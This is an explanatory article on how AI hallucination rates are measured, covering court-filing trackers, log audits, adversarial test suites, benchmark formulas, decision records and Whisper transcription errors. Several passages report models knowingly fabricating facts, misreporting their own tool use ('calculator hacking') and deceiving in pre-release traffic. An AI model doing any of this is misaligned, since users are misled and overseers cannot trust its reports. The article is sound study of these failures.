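# Measuring how often AI systems hallucinate: audits of decision records and adversarial test suites

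## Two ways to find out how often an AI system makes things up

An AI system hallucinates when it states something as fact that is false or that the material supplied to it does not support. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage with plausible words. False sentences read as smoothly as true ones, so users can rarely tell them apart by the wording. Anyone who runs, buys or regulates such a system needs another way to find out how often it hallucinates. One way is to check a sample of what the system has already produced in use. The other is to give it questions chosen because AI systems tend to get them wrong.

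Most people encounter the problem through single incidents. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the week and got no refund, although an Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation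 and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision establishes what Moffatt read on the screen. It contains nothing on how often the chatbot gave that answer, and Rivers had no need to ask. He did note that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. For frequency this matters a good deal. An older, scripted chatbot returns the same stored text to everyone who asks the same question, so it would have misled every such customer. A language model composes each answer afresh and might have misled one customer in a thousand. Moffatt's screenshot fits either story. (Only in the second would the answer be a hallucination in the strict sense.)

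### A count of known cases

Collecting more incidents helps less than one might hope. Since April 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated inventions, typically citations of cases that do not exist. He includes a decision when the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and adds some unconfirmed cases at his own discretion. The list held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

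The figure 2,334 is only the numerator of a rate. The denominator might be the number of all court filings drafted with the help of AI, which nobody knows.

The numerator is also uncertain. A law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), gives three reasons to think it is too low: many invented citations escape notice, judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where a researcher would look. Even people counting much the same thing get different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 cases from the United States, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warning notices on 889 and 797 decisions respectively. The total also depends on the unit counted. According to a count in Law360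 Canada, Canadian courts flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. In 29 of those decisions, the court did not settle whether AI was the source. Limited access to records will also make the problem look rarer in countries with closed court records. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is strong because court information is easier to get there.

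*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, mentions that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. About 720 of the American cases on Charlotin's list in June were federal. Dividing the 720 by the 633,000 gives a close to meaningless rate of roughly 0.1%, because the list covers three years and includes only errors that somebody caught. The 633,000 cases were those open in a single year, and nobody used AI in any number of them.

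The denominator of the error rate, the number of filings drafted with AI, is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, looked for signs of AI-assisted drafting in complaints from county courts. It found them in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, and in almost none from 2022. But it also found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. An error rate that used this detector's count as its denominator could therefore vary almost tenfold for the same filings.

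Without a denominator, even the direction of change is debatable. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from October, cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, as evidence that the number of cases keeps growing. Both can be true because a running total can only go up. The quarterly fall is more informative, but better models are only one possible cause. Lawyers may have started checking their citations, or judges may have tired of writing about them. Late discoveries may also still raise the figures for recent quarters. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, but "that many" is a judgement about a fraction,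 and he has counted only the numerator.

The same gap appears in comparisons between groups. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally assigns 64% of his 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms. These shares do not show that self-represented people are three or four times as likely to file an invented citation, because that would also require knowing how many filings each group drafted with AI and how closely judges read each group's citations. Lee warns that his figures do not establish comparative rates and that his list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents.

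Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues for a central federal collection because "the true numbers are not clear" from informal databases. This would give a better count of cases, which may be enough to judge the burden on courts. But calculating how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications also requires the total number of AI-assisted filings, which the collection would not provide.

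### The parts of a system and of a test

In an experiment, researchers can count all the citations a model produces and calculate what share are hallucinated. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu and colleagues describe giving the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. For GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, 6.57% of the citations were hallucinated, a significantly higher rate than for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

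A prompt is the text someone sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. A benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the responses, so that different systems can be given the same test. The grader is the person or AI model that decides whether a response contains a hallucination. In this experiment the denominator is the number of citations the model generated, so 6.57% is the rate per citation, and the rate per document would be different.

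The result can be consistent with Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of court cases. The experiment covers only free models, the newest of which predates the decline, and it measures what a model writes before any human has reviewed it. Charlotin counts a case only after a person has filed the text and a judge has objected to it. Lawyers who look up every citation before filing therefore lower his count without changing the model's error rate.

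Commercial systems usually have more parts than a model alone. Many use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Some models can also make tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a database search or a calculator, and use the results in their responses. Liu and colleagues tested how well models that could search legal databases and the open web checked other people's citations. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the planted errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Retrieval does not eliminate hallucination. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

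A log is the data a system stores about what it does as it works. A decision record is the part of the log that covers one case. It includes the input, the documents and tools used, the output, the version of the system, and whatever a human did next.

### The log audit and the adversarial test suite

A log audit examines a system that people are already using. The auditor establishes the sampling frame, the full list of records that could be sampled, and draws records from it, ideally at random. A grader then compares each one with evidence of what was true. If Air Canada had a complete log of its chatbot's conversations, an auditor could have drawn a few hundred exchanges about fares, compared each with the airline's actual policy, and calculated the fraction that contained hallucinations, which cannot be calculated from Moffatt's screenshot. The audit estimates prevalence, the share of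 all cases in actual use that contain a hallucination. Its great advantage is that the questions come from real customers, in the proportions in which they ask them. Its drawback is that it covers only the version of the system that was running at the time, and only the errors that a grader can recognise from the surviving evidence. An error that occurs once in 50,000 cases will probably not turn up in a sample of 500.

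The builder of an adversarial test suite writes, collects or generates questions that are likely to make a system fail, settles the right answers in advance, and runs the system on all of them. For an airline, these might be questions about a passenger who has already flown, a fare rule that changed last week, or a discount that has never existed. The builder can run the suite before any customer meets the system, repeat it on every new version, and include rare situations without waiting for them to occur. However, the builder also chooses the proportion of hard cases to easy ones, which need not match the proportion in real use. Removing the twenty easiest questions will normally raise the failure rate, even though the system hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues tested their citation checkers on about 1,300 items, planting errors in excerpts from legal briefs, most of them filed between 2012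 and 2021. They chose the share of bad citations themselves, so it doesn't indicate the share in court filings, but the set can still show which errors a checker misses.

### An insurer's assistant and two inferences

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to draft 100,000 coverage decisions a month. When a customer claims for water damage, the assistant retrieves the customer's policy wording, makes a tool call to the claims database to check whether the policy was in force, and drafts a letter granting or refusing the claim, with reasons. An employee reads the draft and sends it, corrects it or discards it. One day the insurer sends a letter refusing a claim under an exclusion for slow leaks that isn't in the customer's policy. The customer complains, and the insurer pays.

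Suppose the insurer upholds 12 complaints of this kind in a month. Unlike anyone studying court filings, it knows its denominator, so it can calculate a rate of upheld complaints of 12 in 100,000, or 0.012%. But customers don't complain if they trust the letter or if the assistant wrongly granted them cover. The complaints also exclude drafts that an employee corrected before posting.

So the insurer tries both methods. Its auditors check 500 decision records and find a hallucination in 10 of them. Its engineers write 200 difficult claims, with overlapping policies, missing documents and misleading descriptions of the damage, and the assistant hallucinates in 60. From the audit, a manager might conclude that 2% of drafts are faulty, about 2,000 a month. From the test, the same manager might conclude that 30% are, about 30,000 a month. Each conclusion rests on an inference that sounds like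 common sense:

- "We checked n records and found k errors, so the rate is k/n."
- "The system failed x% of a hard test, so it fails about x% of the time."

Published reports apply the second method to real products. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a Google model's score on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article's summary restates this score as a claim that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also gives a rate of 3.3% for an older Google model on simple summaries and mentions studies of clinical and legal settings with rates above 60%.

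## What counts as a hallucination, and what the rate is counted over

To interpret a claim that a model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", readers need to know which statements the testers counted as hallucinations and what the 4.2% is a share of. Testers differ on both, sometimes within one company, so the measured rate for the same model can vary severalfold.

### False, unsupported, or both

A statement can count as a hallucination because it is false, or because the documents given to the system don't support it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses only the first standard, describing hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". That standard suits a chatbot answering from memory, because there are no documents to check its answers against. The insurer's assistant works from documents, so both standards apply to its letters,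 and a statement can meet one but fail the other.

If the assistant retrieves last year's policy wording and quotes it word for word, the quotation is fully supported by the retrieved document but false about the customer's current policy. It still counts as a hallucination because the customer reads a falsehood presented as fact. The fault is in the document store, so a better model would not fix it. A grader who checks letters only against the retrieved documents will miss the error.

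A true statement that the documents don't contain is harder to classify. Suppose the letter correctly says that the customer's street flooded in March, but nothing in the file shows it. If the insurer told the assistant to rely only on the file, the statement is a hallucination, because the assistant had no basis for it and the same habit will eventually produce false statements. If the assistant was free to use general knowledge, only false statements should count. Either rule is defensible, but the auditor has to choose one before grading starts.

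OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its model GPT-5.2, describes a test that removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. Without the chart, the model has no source, so any specific answer is unsupported, even if it happens to be correct. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it responds, attempted an answer in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% under strict format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. Its predecessor attempted an answer in about 34% of cases with or without those rules. An integer-only rule doesn't allow the model to report that the chart is missing, so part of the 88.8% measures how well the model follows format instructions.

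The words "presented as established" in the definition exclude fiction and open guesses. "The leak probably began in spring" is an open guess because "probably" marks it as one. Confident claims still count as presented as established, even if a standing notice below them says that AI can make mistakes.

### Inventions, errors, outdated facts and omissions

The insurer's bad letter cited an exclusion for slow leaks that wasn't in the policy. If the policy had contained the exclusion, but the letter had given its time limit as 14 days instead of 30, the letter would have misstated a real clause. Both errors are hallucinations, but they require different checks. A clerk can catch an invented clause by searching the policy for it, but has to read a real clause to catch a wrong number in it.

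It is fairest to judge a claim by what was true on the day the assistant wrote the letter. Otherwise, each time the insurer changed a rule, statements that were correct when written would be counted as hallucinations. Benchmark builders can write the date into the question. In an example from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about which Privy Council case did so in 2020.

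Omissions should be counted separately from hallucinations. A letter that correctly refuses a claim but leaves out the 60-day appeal deadline contains nothing false, though the omission may harm the customer more than a wrong date would. If the letter adds that the customer has no further options, that sentence is a hallucination. An insurer that tracks only hallucinations could improve its figures by making its letters shorter.

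An assistant can make the correct decision but invent the reason for it. For example, a policy lapses in January, a pipe bursts in February, and the assistant refuses the claim by citing an exclusion for slow leaks that the policy does not contain. The refusal is correct because the policy had lapsed, but the stated reason is a hallucination. An audit that scores only decisions will record a success, while the customer prepares to appeal against the invented exclusion. An assistant can also make a bad decision in a letter that contains only true statements. A hallucination rate therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of wrong decisions.

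### Knowing fabrication and honest mistake

None of this depends on whether the system had any sign that its statement was false, which in a person would separate a lie from a mistake. For language models, researchers use the chain of thought as a proxy. This is the working text that many models produce before the final response, and a grader can compare the two. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses the category "Fabricated Facts" for responses that present information as true although the chain of thought indicates that it is not.

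Read literally, that category can include a true statement. If a model treats a date as made up in its chain of thought, the response fits the category even if the date happens to be correct and a fact-checker would pass it. The category also excludes false statements that the model makes confidently, with no sign of doubt in its chain of thought.

Williams and colleagues also track false accounts of how a model arrived at its answer. In what they call calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The result may well be right, but the hallucination is about the model's own actions, so a grader needs the record of tool calls to catch it.

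### One set of answers, three rates

Once graders agree on what counts as a hallucination, they still have to choose a denominator for the rate. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The last three rows below come from dividing figures in the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
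|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Wrong, out of everything not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

The false-answer rate of o4-mini is nearly three times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini when counted over all questions, but only 1.4 times when counted over attempted answers. The rate over all questions predicts how many false answers a person will receive after putting many such questions to the model. Someone who already has an answer needs the rate over attempted answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted an answer, it was wrong more often than right, even though its rate over all questions was 26%. The last row measures overconfidence. It gives the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave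 a false answer instead of abstaining.

AA-Omniscience uses the last form. Its graders sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the four counts, Jackson and colleagues define

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, has the same formula, which excludes correct answers. The 4.2% that Voss reported for Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore a share of the questions the model did not get right, and "of the time" would be accurate only for a model that got nothing right. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would have given false answers to 4.2% of the other 40%, or about 1.7% of all questions.

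The two readings can give very different figures for the same model. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model, has the highest accuracy on the page, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, give or take several points for rounding. The lowest rates on the page are 4%, for two Gemini 4 models, and 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A small model can get a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question. OpenAI makes a related point about a question in Māori: a model with no ability in the language can decline to answer, while one with a little ability has to estimate its confidence.

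A model can have a low hallucination rate on this measure and still be a poor source of answers. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. Haiku's rate is counted over the 84% of questions it didn't get right, so it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions, more than it answered correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's attempts were false, compared with 50% for Grok 4.

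The formula also leaves out correct answers, so the rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If its successor answers 20 of those 30 correctly and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. A milder form of this effect may have occurred in real models. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but had the same 88% hallucination rate. When Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over the previous version, its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder attributes the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain, which is plausible, but a larger share of correct answers would by itself have pushed the rate up.

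Comparisons over time also need care because the set of questions has changed. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. Artificial Analysis attributes the fall to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models.

### From claims to responses

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for one short fact at a time. A letter from the insurer's assistant might make seven claims, and the customer is misled if any of them is false. Let *p* be the probability that a single claim is false and *n* the number of claims. If errors strike claims independently, all *n* are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false claim is

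1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.8% of claims are false and each letter makes seven claims, about 5.5% of letters (1 − 0.992⁷) contain at least one false claim. A customer who received ten such letters would have a 43% chance of receiving at least one false claim. The same assistant's hallucination rate can therefore be 0.8% per claim, 5.5% per letter or 43% per customer.

Errors are seldom independent. If the assistant retrieves the wrong policy, most of the claims that follow will be false. Suppose 1,000 letters contain seven claims each, and 56 of the 7,000 claims are false, or 0.8%. If no letter contains more than one false claim, 56 letters are faulty, or 5.6%. If every faulty letter contains seven, only eight letters are faulty, or 0.8%. When responses are equally long, the rate per response always lies between *p* and *n* times *p*, where *p* is the rate per claim and *n* is the number of claims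 per response. Clustering moves the rate per response towards the lower end, so fewer customers are misled, but each of them receives more false claims.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both kinds of rate for four models.

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
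| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent, a rate of 4.5% per claim would put at least one error in about 29% of responses. The chart shows 4.8%, but that column counts only responses with a major error. Either the errors cluster heavily or most of them are minor, and the chart doesn't show which. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per response, perhaps because its responses contained more claims.

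The rate per claim also depends on how the grader divides the text into claims. "Your policy, which began in 2021, excludes slow leaks" can be counted as one claim or two. A response that repeats the customer's name, address and policy number adds three claims to the denominator that are easy to get right. Such padding lowers the rate per claim without helping anyone, which is a good reason to prefer rates per response when people act on the response as a whole.

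### Two OpenAI figures for the same model

OpenAI has published two error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, one counted over claims and the other over responses. According to the news site Aigazine, which took the numbers from charts in the system card, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives a rate close to the second, with errors in 6.1% of ChatGPT answers when web search was on and 12.0% when it was off. Williams and colleagues found 267.7 fabricated facts per 100,000 assistant turns, or 0.27%. A turn is one response in a conversation, so this rate has nearly the same denominator as the 5.8% figure, which is about 22 times as large.

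Most of the gap probably comes from the numerators. For the 5.8% figure, OpenAI had a grading model with web access look for factual errors, whether or not the chain of thought contained any doubt. For the 0.27% figure, the grader looked for a conflict between the response and the chain of thought. If a model gives the wrong opening date for a museum and its chain of thought shows no doubt, the error counts toward the first figure but not the second. Knowing fabrication, at least when the chain of thought reveals it, seems to be much rarer than plain error.

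The prompts differ too. The system card describes them only as representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum for the closely matching figures in its announcement. Williams and colleagues graded responses the model had actually sent to users, but only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding traffic from OpenAI's Codex product and every conversation with an attached file, which is where one would look for unsupported statements about documents. Neither source gives enough information to calculate how much of the gap the prompts explain. It also doesn't follow that one error in 22 is deliberate, because a fabricated fact need not be a major error, or even false.

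A third figure comes from the system card, which reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of pre-release traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI counted fabricated facts and citations, misreported tool results, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and other misrepresentations. The rate quoted for this model could therefore be 0.27%, 1.6% or 5.8%.

Even rates that one company publishes under the same label can stop being comparable over time. In August 2025, the rate for gpt-5-thinking was 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Aigazine reports that in the December comparison, GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. The claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models, but a model update alone is unlikely to have moved the two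 rates in opposite directions. A change in the prompts or grading seems more likely.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, 24% to 22%, but gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, so these extra wrong answers don't lower o4-mini's rank. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why language models hallucinate*, the paper that OpenAI's post summarises, that this kind of scoring helps hallucinations persist.

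The first step in the paper's argument is that a language model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, produces errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Generating a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because the model must implicitly make that judgment for every candidate. Some facts also follow no pattern that a model could learn. OpenAI's example is birthdays, which can't be predicted from anything else about a person, whereas spelling follows learnable rules. Errors aren't strictly inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none.

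The second step in the argument is that later training fails to remove the errors because accuracy scores reward guessing. A model that guesses a birthday it doesn't know has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains gets zero. Over thousands of questions the guessing model scores higher, so developers who compete on accuracy end up building models that guess. In its post, OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty and giving partial credit for appropriate uncertainty. It adds that a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of mainstream ones still reward guessing.

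If a test gives one point for a right answer, none for an abstention, and subtracts *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average. This is positive only when *q* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With *k* = 1 it does so only above 50% confidence, and with *k* = 9 only above 90%. On the SimpleQA results, *k* = 1 gives gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51. o4-mini scores higher when there is no penalty, but any penalty above about 0.04 of a point reverses the order.

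The argument about incentives is good, and the SimpleQA table shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. But the table can't show that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models it compares differ in many other ways.

There are also real objections to penalties. AA-Omniscience uses *k* = 1 for its main score, and Jackson and colleagues concede that a model abstaining on every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. They reply that no model came close to doing so, since the lowest share of questions attempted was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. That is less reassuring about future models, which might be trained for this score, than about the models tested, which were not.

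No single penalty suits every use. If an abstention by the insurer's assistant costs $10 of an employee's time and a false letter costs $200 on average, the assistant should draft a letter only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. A pub quiz team could answer with much less confidence. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues for penalties only in tests of factual knowledge. It accepts that attempts that might fail are useful elsewhere, as in programming, where a developer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work.

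Hedged answers are also hard to score. In AA-Omniscience, "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer. There is no separate category for "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure", so it counts as incorrect if the year is wrong. Partial credit would be fairer, but the grader would then have to decide how much doubt the wording conveys. Imprecise answers are already graded more leniently. If the correct figure for the heat content of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is graded partially correct, so it counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator.

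These objections concern the size of the penalty and where to apply it. They don't justify accuracy-only scoring, which sets the penalty at zero and so treats an invented policy exclusion as no worse than an admission of ignorance. Artificial Analysis already uses a compromise. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under that rule, the imaginary successor model that turned 20 abstentions into correct answers would gain 2 points for accuracy and lose 1.25 for hallucination, despite making no new mistakes. A penalty on wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

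### Weighting by severity

All the rates described so far give a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrongful refusal, unless the tester sets a threshold for severity. OpenAI sets one when it counts only responses with a "major" error. Artificial Analysis does so in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, where a single "material" hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A client would see a brief with an invented precedent in much the same way. A threshold is simple to report, but the result depends on what the grader considers major, and ten errors just below the threshold are not counted.

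The alternative is to weight each hallucination by its severity. Suppose the 10 hallucinations that the insurer's auditors found in 500 records consist of 6 trivial slips, 3 wrong amounts and 1 wrongful refusal. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, they total 6 + 30 + 100 = 136 points. A new version of the assistant produces 20 hallucinations in 500 records: 18 trivial slips, 2 wrong amounts and no wrongful refusals, which total 38 points. The plain rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the weighted total has fallen by almost three quarters.

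The result depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 10 and 100, the old version scores 17 and the new one 22, which reverses the ranking. The insurer can base its weights on what past mistakes cost in refunds and staff time, but the builder of a public benchmark has no such costs to use. Severe errors are also rare, so a weighted total can depend on very few cases. With the original weights, one letter accounts for 100 of the 136 points. Publishing the number of errors at each level lets readers apply their own weights.

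Testers can also account for severity in their choice of prompts. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that had been flagged for factual errors. Not every error on a high-stakes topic is serious, since a medical answer can get the year of a drug's approval wrong and the dose right. A relative reduction also doesn't give the base rate, so 52.5% fewer could mean a fall from 10% of claims to 4.75%, or from 1% to 0.475%.

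## What a decision record contains and what it can be checked against

Suppose an auditor at the insurer has settled on a definition of hallucination, a denominator and a severity scale, and opens the record of the letter that refused a claim under an exclusion for slow leaks. If the record holds only the letter, the auditor can't grade it, because a well-written letter doesn't show whether the customer's policy contains such an exclusion. The auditor needs something to compare the letter with, either in the record or elsewhere.

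### The fields of an auditable record

The table lists what the insurer should store for each claim, and the question that nobody can answer later if the field is missing.

| Field | In the insurer's case | Question that becomes unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim form, photographs and messages | Did the letter misstate what the customer reported? |
| Retrieved documents as they stood | The policy text the assistant received that day | Did the assistant invent the exclusion or copy it from an outdated document? |
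| Prompt and model version | The standing instructions and the exact release of the model | Did the system now in use make this error, or an earlier one? |
| Tool calls with results | The query to the claims database and its reply | Did the assistant check that the policy was in force, and what came back? |
| Output | The draft as the assistant wrote it | Which errors did the assistant make, and which did an employee add? |
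| Human edits | The employee's changes and the letter as sent | Did the error reach the customer? |
| Final outcome | Payment, appeal or complaint, and how it ended | Was the decision right, and what did a mistake cost? |
| Time | The time of each step | What was true when the assistant wrote the letter? |

Storing only a link to a document saves space, but the document may change before an audit. Suppose the assistant quotes the June policy wording correctly and the insurer replaces the file in July. An auditor who follows the link in September will compare a June letter with the July wording, and may mark a correct quotation as a hallucination. If the assistant instead invented an exclusion for slow leaks in June, and the July wording adds one, the invented exclusion will look genuine. Storing a copy of the text the assistant received prevents both mistakes, as does linking to an archive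 that never overwrites old versions.

Some software saves an employee's corrections over the draft, which erases what the assistant wrote. Discarded drafts may not be kept at all. The insurer's auditors found hallucinations in 10 of 500 drafts. Suppose employees had discarded 20 of the 500, including 8 of the faulty ones, and sent the rest unchanged. An auditor who could see only the letters sent would find 2 faulty ones in 480, or 0.4%. That is a fair estimate of the error rate in the letters customers receive, but the assistant's rate is still 2%. The insurer needs both the drafts and the letters to calculate both rates.

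Medicine has the same problem with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A policy paper, *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, cites research by Gerke and Simon that found no shared standard for how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes. It recommends that vendors store a timestamp and speaker label for each turn of speech. One AI-drafted note in California listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. An auditor checking that note against a transcript without speaker labels would find the medication mentioned and might well pass the note.

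### Four kinds of evidence

Checking against the source in the record usually takes the least work. The auditor reads the policy text that the assistant received and looks for the exclusion. This check misses errors in the source itself, as in the example of last year's policy wording. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes on simulated consultations in which the interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12. Ten of the 20 were errors in interpreting the patient's words, and of these the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten. A grader who compared those notes with what the interpreter said would pass them, although they are false about the patient.

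Auditors can find errors of that kind only by checking the record against outside sources. They can look up the customer's current policy in the insurer's main system, or the rainfall in March in the weather records, as Liu and colleagues looked up citations in court databases. The evidence has to suit the claim. A sound recording can show whether a doctor asked about chest pain, but is unlikely to show whether the doctor listened to the patient's heart. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* describes a study of 180 consultations with nine physicians, which used both audio recordings and observers in the room for this reason.

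Some statements need an expert's judgement. If the letter describes the damage as typical of long-term seepage, the auditor cannot check this against a database and has to ask a loss adjuster. Adjusters may disagree, so it is better to ask two independently and have a third resolve any differences.

The last kind of evidence is a later outcome, such as a plumber opening the wall and finding a burst pipe. This is better evidence about the cause of the damage than any reading of the file, but it arrives months later and bears on only one of the letter's seven claims. Outcomes mostly show whether a decision was correct, and a correct decision can come with an invented reason, as with the lapsed policy.

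### Transcripts checked against audio

The source is clearest when a system's only task is to copy it. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, turns recordings into text, so any sentence that nobody spoke is a hallucination. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through the model in April and May 2023. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers used the archive's human transcripts as the ground truth.

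The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next while real speech comes out much the same. A program then picked out recordings where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper's text was longer than the human transcript. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", one run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other added one about egg wash. Manual review confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings.

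The headline rate of 1.4% counts recordings that produced a hallucination in at least one of two runs (187 of 13,140). Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained hallucinations, which is closer to the rate someone who transcribes each recording once should expect. About 38% of the 312 contained violence, invented facts about people, or false signs of authority such as website addresses. In one case, Whisper added a blood-soaked stroller to a speaker's description of a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat.

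Both rates are probably too low. The program didn't flag words that Whisper invented identically in both runs, and it would also have missed invented words that replaced real ones without making the transcript longer. The researchers also left out invented text in other languages.

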